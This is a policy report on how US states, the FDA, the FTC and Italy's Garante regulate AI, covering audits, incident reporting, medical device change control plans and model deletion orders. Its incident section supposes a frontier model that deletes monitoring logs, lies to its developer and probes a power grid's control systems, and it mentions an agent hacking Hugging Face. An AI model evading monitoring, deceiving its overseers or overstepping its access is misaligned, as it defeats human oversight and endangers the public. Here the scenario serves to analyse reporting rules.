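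The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

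However, the auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A company with a modest framework could pass easily while one with a more ambitious framework failed. The audit would still make symbolic compliance harder, since an outsider has to compare the company's promises with what its staff did.

### Copying before there was experience

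The states copied from one another before any of them could have learned much. Hochul agreed in December 2025 to adopt California's text, before California's law had taken effect. By 6 February 2026, five weeks after it did, Illinois legislators had a bill with the same title as California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) also proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. That bill did not get past committee, but SB 315 passed in May with much of the same content.

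Copying may still have been sensible. It lets a developer write one framework for three states instead of three, and Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But if the template has a fault, all three states now have it, and they are unlikely to discover it by comparing results because their laws are so similar.

The differences between the states come largely from bills that failed. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and undergo yearly audits. New York's original bill repeated the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois adopted both requirements. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, the same phrase SB 1047 used. Legislators can evidently reuse a requirement from a bill that never became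 law, but they can't learn from that bill how the requirement works in practice.

Illinois legislators adjusted the audit requirements after hearing objections. Senate Republicans, the AI company Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns, and the final text clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. Their support suggests that the duties are workable, but also that the bill requires little more than these companies were willing to do.

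### The same incident in two states

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses a frontier model internally to write code. On Friday 26 February 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the monitoring logs. On Monday 1 March, the company concludes that the model deleted the missing entries, lied about it and used the gaps to search for ways into a power company's control systems, though nobody has been hurt.

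This probably counts as a critical safety incident under the shared definition, which includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

In California, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident, so it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to a memo by Hochul quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York report is due on Thursday 4 March. If there were an imminent danger of death or serious injury, California would require the company to alert a suitable authority,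 such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both states require the same short report. IRMI lists New York's requirements as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A company could send both states the same document, but it will know much more by California's 15-day deadline than by New York's three-day one. California is therefore likely to get fuller reports, though New York is likely to have a better chance to act while the problem is still going on.

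The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. A company that wants more time under New York's deadline has some reason to delay its formal conclusion. Illinois leaves less room for delay because its 72 hours start when the company has a reasonable belief. If the gaps in the logs were suspicious enough to support that belief, the Illinois report would be due on Monday 1 March, the day the company finished investigating.

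New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours under a 2017 rule. The new office can learn from colleagues there how to handle hurried first reports, but it will need other staff to judge whether a model deceived anyone.

Many real incidents would fall outside the definition. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 apparently injured nobody, so the hack would count only if it caused catastrophic damage or if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Less serious failures can go unreported, even though they happen more often and regulators could learn more from them.

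### What the first filings in California show

California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Several were already doing so voluntarily, so the frameworks' existence is weak evidence that the law changed anything. But the law did make the frameworks binding, so a company that ignores its own now risks a fine.

The more informative filings are secret. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, as the California Legislature's bill analysis explains, and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The state's public records law does not give outsiders access to either. The office's first public report on incidents, which will combine the cases and remove the names, is due in 2027. Until then, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how many reports, if any, it has received.

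Publishing a detailed account of a security failure could help someone repeat it. But keeping California's reports secret meant that New York and Illinois wrote their laws without seeing whether those reports were useful. Illinois legislators will also have to wait for evidence from their own state, since its first yearly report is not due until January 2029.

### Thresholds that age

All three laws use computing power to decide which models they cover and revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. These numbers are easy to copy and to check, and they go out of date in different ways.

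The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's, so a model can be classed as a systemic risk under European law but be too small for the American laws to cover. Illinois counts computing power used in later training as well as the first run, which closes a loophole. Otherwise the threshold has the same weaknesses as the EU's. As hardware improves, more companies will also cross it with models that are no longer exceptional.

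The $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047 and New York's first bill would probably have become outdated faster. A training run that costs $150 million one year might cost $75 million after the price of computing halves. The same model would then have fallen outside the law, even though it was no safer. Both states were right to abandon this threshold, though neither seems to have done so for this reason.

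Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but only $400 million in sales would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models. However, it could train the most powerful model in the world without publishing a safety framework or, in Illinois, undergoing an audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's amendment replaced a definition based on computing power with this revenue test. The change made the law narrower but easier to combine with California's.

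Changing these numbers will be slower than in Europe, where the Commission can adjust the computing threshold by delegated act. California's Department of Technology and Illinois's emergency agency can recommend updates, but the state legislatures have to pass them.

### Federal pressure

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It named Colorado's law, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, and told the attorney general to challenge laws that did not fit the administration's "minimally burdensome" approach. It also threatened states' federal broadband funding. An executive order can't override a state law, which takes Congress or a court, but lawsuits and lost funding can make the law expensive for a state to keep.

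In its complaint against Colorado, the Justice Department argued that the law's protections against discrimination forced companies to take account of race and sex, and that its disclosure duties unconstitutionally compelled companies to speak. The rewrite removed the duties behind the first argument but kept many disclosures. The frontier laws in other states consist mainly of disclosures, so a court that accepted the second argument could endanger them as well. Federal pressure on Colorado has continued since the rewrite. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission that creates more uncertainty for companies.

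New York and Illinois have prepared for federal rules. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk. Illinois lets a company comply by following a federal standard, provided it is at least roughly as strict as the state law and includes independent audits. If Congress adopted the same template nationally, companies could keep their frameworks and reporting procedures and send the reports to a federal agency. If Congress barred state AI laws without replacing them, publishing a safety framework would become voluntary again.

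## The US Food and Drug Administration and software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI medical device, a system for rechecking cervical smears, in 1995, almost thirty years before the EU had an AI Office. The FDA works under a law written for products that don't change after they go on sale. For much of the past decade, the agency has looked for a way to let companies improve their software without a full review of every change.

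### A law for finished products

Congress created the present system for regulating medical devices in 1976 and divided devices into three classes by risk. The law covers products, including software, that a company intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It excludes software for hospital administration, most fitness apps, and some tools that advise doctors and let them check the reasons for the advice.

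A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell a device of moderate or high risk, and it can get that permission in three ways. The table's September 2026 counts of AI devices come from IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*.

| Route | Devices | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 1,553 |
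| De Novo classification | New types of low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective under conditions the FDA sets for its type | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence supports the device itself | 21 |

To get a new device cleared, such as a program for finding lung nodules, a company compares it with an earlier device, called a predicate. The company must show that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. De Novo is for devices without a predicate. Once the FDA accepts a De Novo device, other companies can use it as a predicate.

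The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A company can make minor changes to cleared software and record them in its own files. It needs a new clearance if a change could cause significant harm or significantly affects how well the device works. This requirement is awkward for machine learning because companies usually retrain a model to make it work better.

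Repeated clearances are also slow. In 2025 the median AI device took 142 days from submission to clearance, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug and device companies. At that pace, a company that retrained its model every three months would finish the next version before the FDA had cleared the previous one.

By 2019, nearly all the AI devices the FDA had authorised used "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the company installs a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new cases, so it might give different results for the same scan in March and in June. The 1976 law does not clearly provide for such a device.

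### Assessing the company instead of the product

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot on the idea that a company with a good record of building and monitoring software should face a lighter review of each product. The FDA would assess the company first, then track how its products performed after sale.

FDA staff met engineers, security specialists, and customer service teams from the nine participating companies, in person or remotely. They collected 250 indicators of how well a company manages its software and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security, and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update and returns to the previous version.

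The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a normal application. Staff first took applications they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the appraisal. Reviewers could work with a one-line statement that the company was precertified, or with a full report, but medium-length summaries only made them ask more questions. In a second round, staff compared real De Novo applications with mock ones built on the appraisals. Every real application still went through normal review, so the pilot could not affect any decision.

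The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), it called the scheme "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and described several legal obstacles:

- A federal law on paperwork requires special permission to collect the same information from ten or more parties, so the FDA stopped at nine companies.
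- The FDA could formally try the scheme only on De Novo devices, and few were available.
- A De Novo decision sets conditions for a whole type of device, so conditions written for one pilot company would also have bound competitors that had never joined.
- The FDA could not make the companies hand over anything that existing law didn't already require.

New powers alone would not have solved every problem. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support decisions. The FDA also found that an appraisal could not replace the review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company with excellent engineers can still train a model on the wrong patients. The agency could not yet even identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough.

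*FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*, an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes an outside lawyer who thought the FDA also wanted more authority to request data on products after sale. The pilot did improve the agency's own capacity, because its staff saw how modern companies automate tests, release small updates continuously and collect live data on malfunctions.

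### The predetermined change control plan

The FDA had meanwhile proposed a narrower idea in a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, published on 2 April 2019 (Covington, *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2019). Under the proposal, a company could describe its future changes when it first applied. The FDA would review the device and the plan together, and the company could later make the planned changes without asking again.

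The 2019 version of the predetermined change control plan had two parts, one describing what the company intended to change and the other describing how it would make and test each change. The FDA had already accepted similar plans for several genetic sequencing tests under De Novo, so it was extending an approach it had tried. In the paper, the FDA also relied on Pre-Cert's idea of appraising companies and warned that the overall approach might need new statutory authority "to implement fully".

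Congress authorized the plans on 29 December 2022, three months after the Pre-Cert report, but did not adopt the company appraisals. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, covers approved and cleared devices of any kind, with or without AI. A company needs no new application for a change consistent with its plan. The FDA can require the plan to include performance standards, labels that reflect the changes, and a notice to users if the device stops working as intended.

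The statute has two limits. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. Other companies can use only the original version as a predicate. Otherwise, a competitor could compare its product with an updated version that the FDA had never examined, and the next competitor could do the same with that product.

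The FDA may not have needed Congress to begin. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to as early as 2020. But the older law generally required a new application for significant changes, and the 2022 power expressly sets that requirement aside. The FDA could experiment with plans case by case, but it needed a targeted change in statute to offer them to any company on a secure legal basis. China's CAC still has no comparable legal basis for its testing of large models.

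The plans come closer to passing the stricter test of learning than most of the changes in China, Europe or the American states. The FDA documented a problem under the old rules, tried a remedy on a few products and kept its review of each device. Congress then legalised only the part that had worked in practice. There is still no evidence that updates made under the plans are safe.

The guidance took longer than the statute. The FDA published a draft in April 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device*, and announced the final version on 4 December 2024 in a Federal Register notice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes the final text as largely consistent with the draft. Some sources date the guidance to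 August 2025 because the FDA issued another final version that month under the same title (2025). Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that this version covers all three routes to market. The first final guidance came five years and eight months after the discussion paper, and the guidance is still only a recommendation.

### Retraining a mammogram reader

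A plan now has three parts: the changes, the protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check. The company tested the original version on 1,000 women, 200 of whom had cancer. The software marked 172 of the 200 cancers, a sensitivity of 86%. It wrongly marked 80 of the 800 women without cancer, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

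The company's plan lists two changes. The company will retrain the model on more mammograms from the same kinds of patients and adapt the software to scanners from another manufacturer. The protocol specifies where the new images will come from, how doctors will confirm each diagnosis and how the company will keep test images out of the training data. It also requires a sensitivity of at least 86% and a false-alarm rate of no more than 10%. The impact assessment describes what could go wrong. For instance, the new images might come mostly from older women and make the software worse for younger ones.

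A year later, the company retrains the model and tests it on a new group of the same size. It might get one of these results:

| | Cancers marked, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 172 (86%) | 80 (10%) | Keep selling it |
| First possible result | 180 (90%) | 76 (9.5%) | Release the update under the plan |
| Second possible result | 184 (92%) | 96 (12%) | Keep the original, or apply to the FDA |

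With the first result, the company records the change, updates the label and tells its customers. It can release the new version within days. Without a plan, it would probably have needed a new clearance, because the update significantly affects performance.

The second result is harder to judge because the software finds 12 more cancers than the original did but also raises 16 more false alarms. Many doctors would accept that exchange, but the company can't make the decision itself because its plan set a limit on false alarms. The limit protects patients by preventing the company from changing its standards after seeing the results, though it sometimes delays a useful update.

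The protocol also needs to prevent a version from passing by luck, which may happen if the company trains twenty versions and tries each on the same 1,000 women. The company should therefore choose its best version using other data and use the final test group only once.

Some changes don't belong in such a plan. Software that diagnosed cancer without a radiologist, for example, would be a much riskier product than the one the company sells now. The FDA's 2019 paper gave a similar example, in which a plan for software that monitors healing scars could not extend to diagnosing melanoma.

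### How many companies use the plans

The FDA's public list held 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, covering decisions up to 29 June. About three quarters of those authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. The FDA authorised 226 AI devices in 2023, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025, counted by decision date. The FDA compiles the list by searching its public summaries for terms related to AI, so the list omits devices whose summaries don't use those terms.

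Few AI devices still have an authorised plan for later changes. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 (10.2%) had one, citing an industry analysis with a narrower count than the FDA's. The figure may be low partly because the final guidance was only weeks old when the year began. Some companies also rarely retrain their models, and writing a plan means deciding early what to change. The figure counts authorised plans, so it doesn't show how often companies update their models.

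### Recalls and weak clinical evidence

IntuitionLabs also summarises a cross-sectional review of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list in October 2023. Companies cited data from a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the device or a comparison group, for only 1.6% of the devices (about 11). They reported patients' health outcomes for fewer than 1%. Companies eventually recalled 5.8% (about 40), mostly because of software defects.

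The clearance route partly explains the evidence on trials. A company that compares its device with a predicate normally doesn't have to prove that patients live longer or recover sooner. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a long line of devices can rest on very little clinical evidence. But the review probably understates what companies submitted, because the FDA's public summaries leave out most of the information in an application.

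The recall figure is harder to interpret. Companies had sold many of the 691 devices for only a year or two, so more recalls were likely to follow. In the United States, a recall can also mean repairing a product, such as with a software patch, rather than removing it. The review's figures don't include similar devices without AI for comparison, so they can't show whether AI makes recalls more likely.

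Both findings matter for change control plans. A plan lets a company repair a covered defect faster, but the company can also introduce one faster. Under a plan, the company usually tests each update the same way it tested the original. If it measured how many tumours the original software marked but not whether patients did better, it will judge later versions by the number of tumours marked too.

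### Generative AI and changes nobody can plan

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In March 2026, the agency gave an app for patients made by RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which gives it priority review but does not permit its sale. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative devices in November 2024 and again in November 2025.

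On 18 August 2026 the FDA published another discussion paper, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts as posing 26 questions. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The delay of nearly four years after ChatGPT's release is less serious than it would be for a regulator starting from nothing, because a company that wants to sell a generative program for diagnosing disease already needs the FDA's permission. But many people ask general chatbots about their symptoms, and US device law probably does not cover a chatbot sold as a general assistant. Like the EU's product-safety model, the law depends heavily on what the maker intends a product for. The new paper does not settle which generative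 functions count as devices.

Change control plans suit the mammogram reader because it has one task with answers that doctors can confirm. A generative assistant might answer thousands of questions in its own words, and two good answers to the same question can look different. This makes it much harder to set a pass mark for the assistant's next version.

Another difficulty is that many device companies will build on a model that someone else controls. Suppose a company sells an assistant that advises patients recovering from surgery, and its supplier replaces the underlying model. The company could not have described this change in its plan, because the supplier had not announced it. It may not notice until patients start getting different advice. If its contract allows, it can stay on the old model while it tests the new one, but the supplier may eventually switch the old one off.

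The FDA has asked what should happen when a company can't fully specify future changes in advance, according to Digital Health Insights. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the agency is considering, which range from keeping records inside the company to getting the FDA's authorisation before each change, with plans as one possibility in between. The FDA also proposes letting model developers voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, so that device companies could refer to that file in their own applications. If a supplier chose to file, device companies would not each have to get the same details from it.

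The FDA is considering testing products' competence before sale, drawing loosely on how hospitals and licensing bodies evaluate doctors, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A broad examination makes sense for a product with no single task. But unlike a doctor, a model that passes can be replaced overnight by its supplier, so the company selling the device would need to know which parts of the examination to repeat.

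The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring after it. Pre-Cert had a similar aim and failed partly because the FDA could not demand the data. The FDA's page for the new paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

### Lighter rules and the question of new powers

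While the FDA considers stricter monitoring for generative devices, it has loosened other rules. By June 2026 it had revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions, in what the Congressional Research Service calls a "somewhat deregulatory approach". It had also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from clearance. An exemption would free reviewers for newer products, but it would also remove the review that companies write change control plans for.

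The agency's workload has grown. Its AI authorisations rose by about 43% between 2024 and 2025, and reviewers assessing a plan must judge future versions of the software as well as the present one. The FDA has responded partly by using AI itself. Its staff now use a system called Elsa when reviewing applications, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. Such a system can probably help reviewers find inconsistencies in a long application, but deciding whether a false-alarm limit is acceptable still requires someone who understands the disease. The agency's leadership is also unsettled. An acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, announced the generative AI paper (2026).

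Some experts and companies think the FDA's existing powers are flexible enough. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it would need to oversee AI devices. Congress then used the FDA's budget for 2026 to order a report, due within 90 days, on whether the agency needs new powers to monitor AI devices after sale. Congress authorised change control plans three years and nine months after the FDA first proposed them for AI. If Congress took as long after the August 2026 paper to grant a power to monitor generative devices, the FDA would get it in May 2030.

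## Privacy and consumer agencies reusing their orders against AI companies

Congress had to change the law before the FDA could offer change control plans to every device company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, made companies delete AI models under existing law, mainly Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has blocked chatbots under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018.

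Both laws are technology-neutral, meaning they regulate a company's conduct regardless of the technology it uses. An agency with such a law can act on a new product within days, but only against harms the law already recognises.

### Deleting the model as well as the data

A company that trained a model on people's photos can delete the photos and go on selling the model. The FTC has therefore made some companies delete both. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement" (Mintz, *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, 2024). The name comes from the older practice of making wrongdoers give up illegal profits.

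| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users to get data for profiling voters | The data and any algorithms derived from it | Deletion extended to algorithms |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, and models built with users' photos | The models were a commercial AI product |
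| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it | A children's privacy law, which also allowed a $1.5 million fine |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and any models derived from them | A five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance |

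The FTC first ordered a company to delete its algorithms in the case against Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt and did not contest the order. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes that case as groundwork for the next one.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC (2021) alleged that the app switched on face recognition automatically and let only users in three US states and the European Union choose whether to use it. According to the JOLT Digest, the company used the photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses under another name. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the resulting models and get people's express consent before using face recognition on their photos.

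Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the agency's proposed face recognition settlement "an important course correction". In a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, he complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from "ill-gotten data". The settlement comes close to meeting the stricter test of learning, because an official identified a defect in the old orders and the new one corrected it. Nobody has shown that the correction deters other companies, though.

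WW, formerly Weight Watchers, was only the third company that the FTC ordered to delete algorithms. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* quotes the journalist Kate Kaye, who suggested at the time that such orders could become more routine.

The Rite Aid order applied the remedy to careless use of AI, without any change in the statute. In the earlier cases, a company had wrongly obtained or kept data. The main complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was that its staff followed or accused innocent customers after its system produced false matches. The FTC treated this as unfair and not merely deceptive. By January 2024, an FTC official was calling deletion a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, Mintz reports.

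### How a settlement guides other companies

All of these companies except Cambridge Analytica settled. A consent order is a settlement that binds only the company that accepts it. The FTC normally publishes its complaint and the proposed order, takes public comments, and then votes on a final version. The agency agreed to make Everalbum's compliance report public after the World Privacy Forum asked for this in a comment, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

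Other companies don't have to obey the FTC's consent order with Everalbum, but their lawyers read it. A lawyer for another photo app could learn from it that a company that trains a model on users' photos without clear consent might have to delete the model. The FTC could then copy the terms into its next settlement. Consent orders can therefore serve as precedents without being rules, which lets the agency adapt much faster than it could by writing regulations.

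The order also gives the FTC more power over the company that signed it. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks an order.

The weakness of this method is that a settlement rarely tests the FTC's reasoning. The company usually admits nothing, and no judge decides whether the alleged conduct was illegal. Another company can refuse to settle and challenge that reasoning in court, and later FTC leaders can reject it.

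### The 2024 cases and the Rytr reversal

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name "Operation AI Comply". According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff described three of the cases as old-fashioned schemes selling deceptive business opportunities. Another concerned DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The ban on deception suits such cases well because it applies to false promises about AI as it does to any others.

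The FTC's case against Rytr was more ambitious. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could, among many other things, draft customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave customers the means to deceive people, and that it was unfair to offer a tool that produced reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy. The final order of 16 December 2024 banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

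The FTC cancelled that order on 22 December 2025, just over a year later. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the agency to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation, and this was the first action from that review, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) traces the plan to an executive order from Trump's first week back in office.

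The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the legal reasons for setting aside the Rytr order. A supplier can be liable for customers' deception if it gives them deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that they will use its product to deceive. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr supported none of these grounds. A user could edit an AI draft into an honest review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, had argued in 2024 that the FTC's theory would also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

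The comparison with pencils is not quite fair, since a pencil maker doesn't keep records of a customer writing thousands of reviews. But the lack of evidence that reviews were published was a real weakness in the case. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, said in the agency's announcement that condemning a technology because of potential misuse "is inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty".

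The reversal doesn't count as learning from experience, because Ferguson and another Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had made the same objections before the order existed, and the FTC cited no experience under the order when cancelling it. The agency's membership had changed, however. Only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

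Those two members could easily reverse the order because the FTC needs no stronger reason to reopen an order than to issue one. Rytr consented, so neither side had reason to defend the settlement. But such reversals are unusual, and Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this one as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

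The FTC's cases about false promises, which rest on its oldest theory, have survived the change of leadership that removed its most novel one. The FTC cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay with approval in the document that cancelled its order against Rytr. Its list of AI actions also includes a completed order against Workado for misrepresenting the accuracy of its detector for AI-written text.

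### Deletion under new leadership

The four deletion orders appear to remain in force. The FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order and proposed the Everalbum order under a Republican chairman, then used the remedy more widely under Lina Khan, a Democrat. Its current leaders could use it too, but seem reluctant.

The FTC's March 2026 case against the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, shows the change. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data, to the face recognition company Clarifai without telling the users. The companies settled without a fine. According to HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid action reframes AI training data as a consumer protection issue*, the settlement forbids misleading statements about data for 20 years and requires ten years of records and reports.

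On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures". He added that all options were on the table but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Mufarrige described the case more simply, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) that the FTC "enforces the privacy promises that companies make".

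Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, nevertheless certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It then confirmed this to US Representative Lori Trahan. The earlier orders may have taught companies to expect deletion, or Clarifai may simply have wanted to end the bad publicity. It probably lost little by deleting the models, because face recognition models from the mid-2010s had little value by then.

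### The inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC has been more cautious about companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers. It used its power to collect information for studies, so it was not accusing the companies of anything. The inquiry has apparently not yet led to published findings or a case.

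The FTC is also considering using Section 5 against state AI laws. According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), the December 2025 executive order against those laws directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs". The FTC has since asked for comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Section 5's ban on deception is broad enough that one set of leaders can use it to make a company delete its model and the next can use it to challenge state AI laws.

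### Italy's bans on Replika and ChatGPT

In February 2023, more than three years before China's rules on companion chatbots took effect, the Garante ordered Luka, the American developer of Replika, to stop processing Italians' personal data. Replika offers users a virtual friend, partner or mentor, and the Garante acted after reading press reports about it. A chatbot can't run without processing what its users type, so the order amounted to a ban.

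Replika was supposed to be for adults, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block people who said they were children, and it could send them sexually explicit replies. Luka cut off access from Italy. In June the Garante suspended the ban on six conditions, including an age check at registration, a clearer privacy policy and a way to report inappropriate replies.

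Luka told the Garante that it had met all six. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes the faults officials found when they tested the app. A child could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one without losing access. Someone the app had rejected was supposed to wait 24 hours, but could try again at once in a private browser window with another email address. The privacy policy was still only in English. The Garante ordered Luka to fix these faults within 30 days and fined it €5 million, as the European Data Protection Board records.

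On 30 March 2023, the Garante used another emergency order to ban ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, 120 days after the chatbot's release and ten days after a data breach. The Garante conditionally suspended the ban on 11 April, the day the CAC published its draft chatbot rules. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) refers to a meeting with OpenAI's leaders on 5 April and two letters in which the company offered to cooperate.

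OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI also added an age check. The Garante then made much the same demands of Replika that June, so it carried lessons in both directions between the two cases.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to. The timing supports this, since the company made them within weeks of losing access to the Italian market. However, the changes left much of the underlying complaint unresolved. The Garante later concluded that OpenAI had failed to identify a legal basis for using personal data before it began training ChatGPT, but it did not order the company to delete the model.

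### How the OpenAI fine fell

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante published the decision on 20 December, according to Chiara (2025). Besides the problem with training data, it found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had informed people poorly, had launched without an age check, and had not run an information campaign the Garante ordered in 2023.

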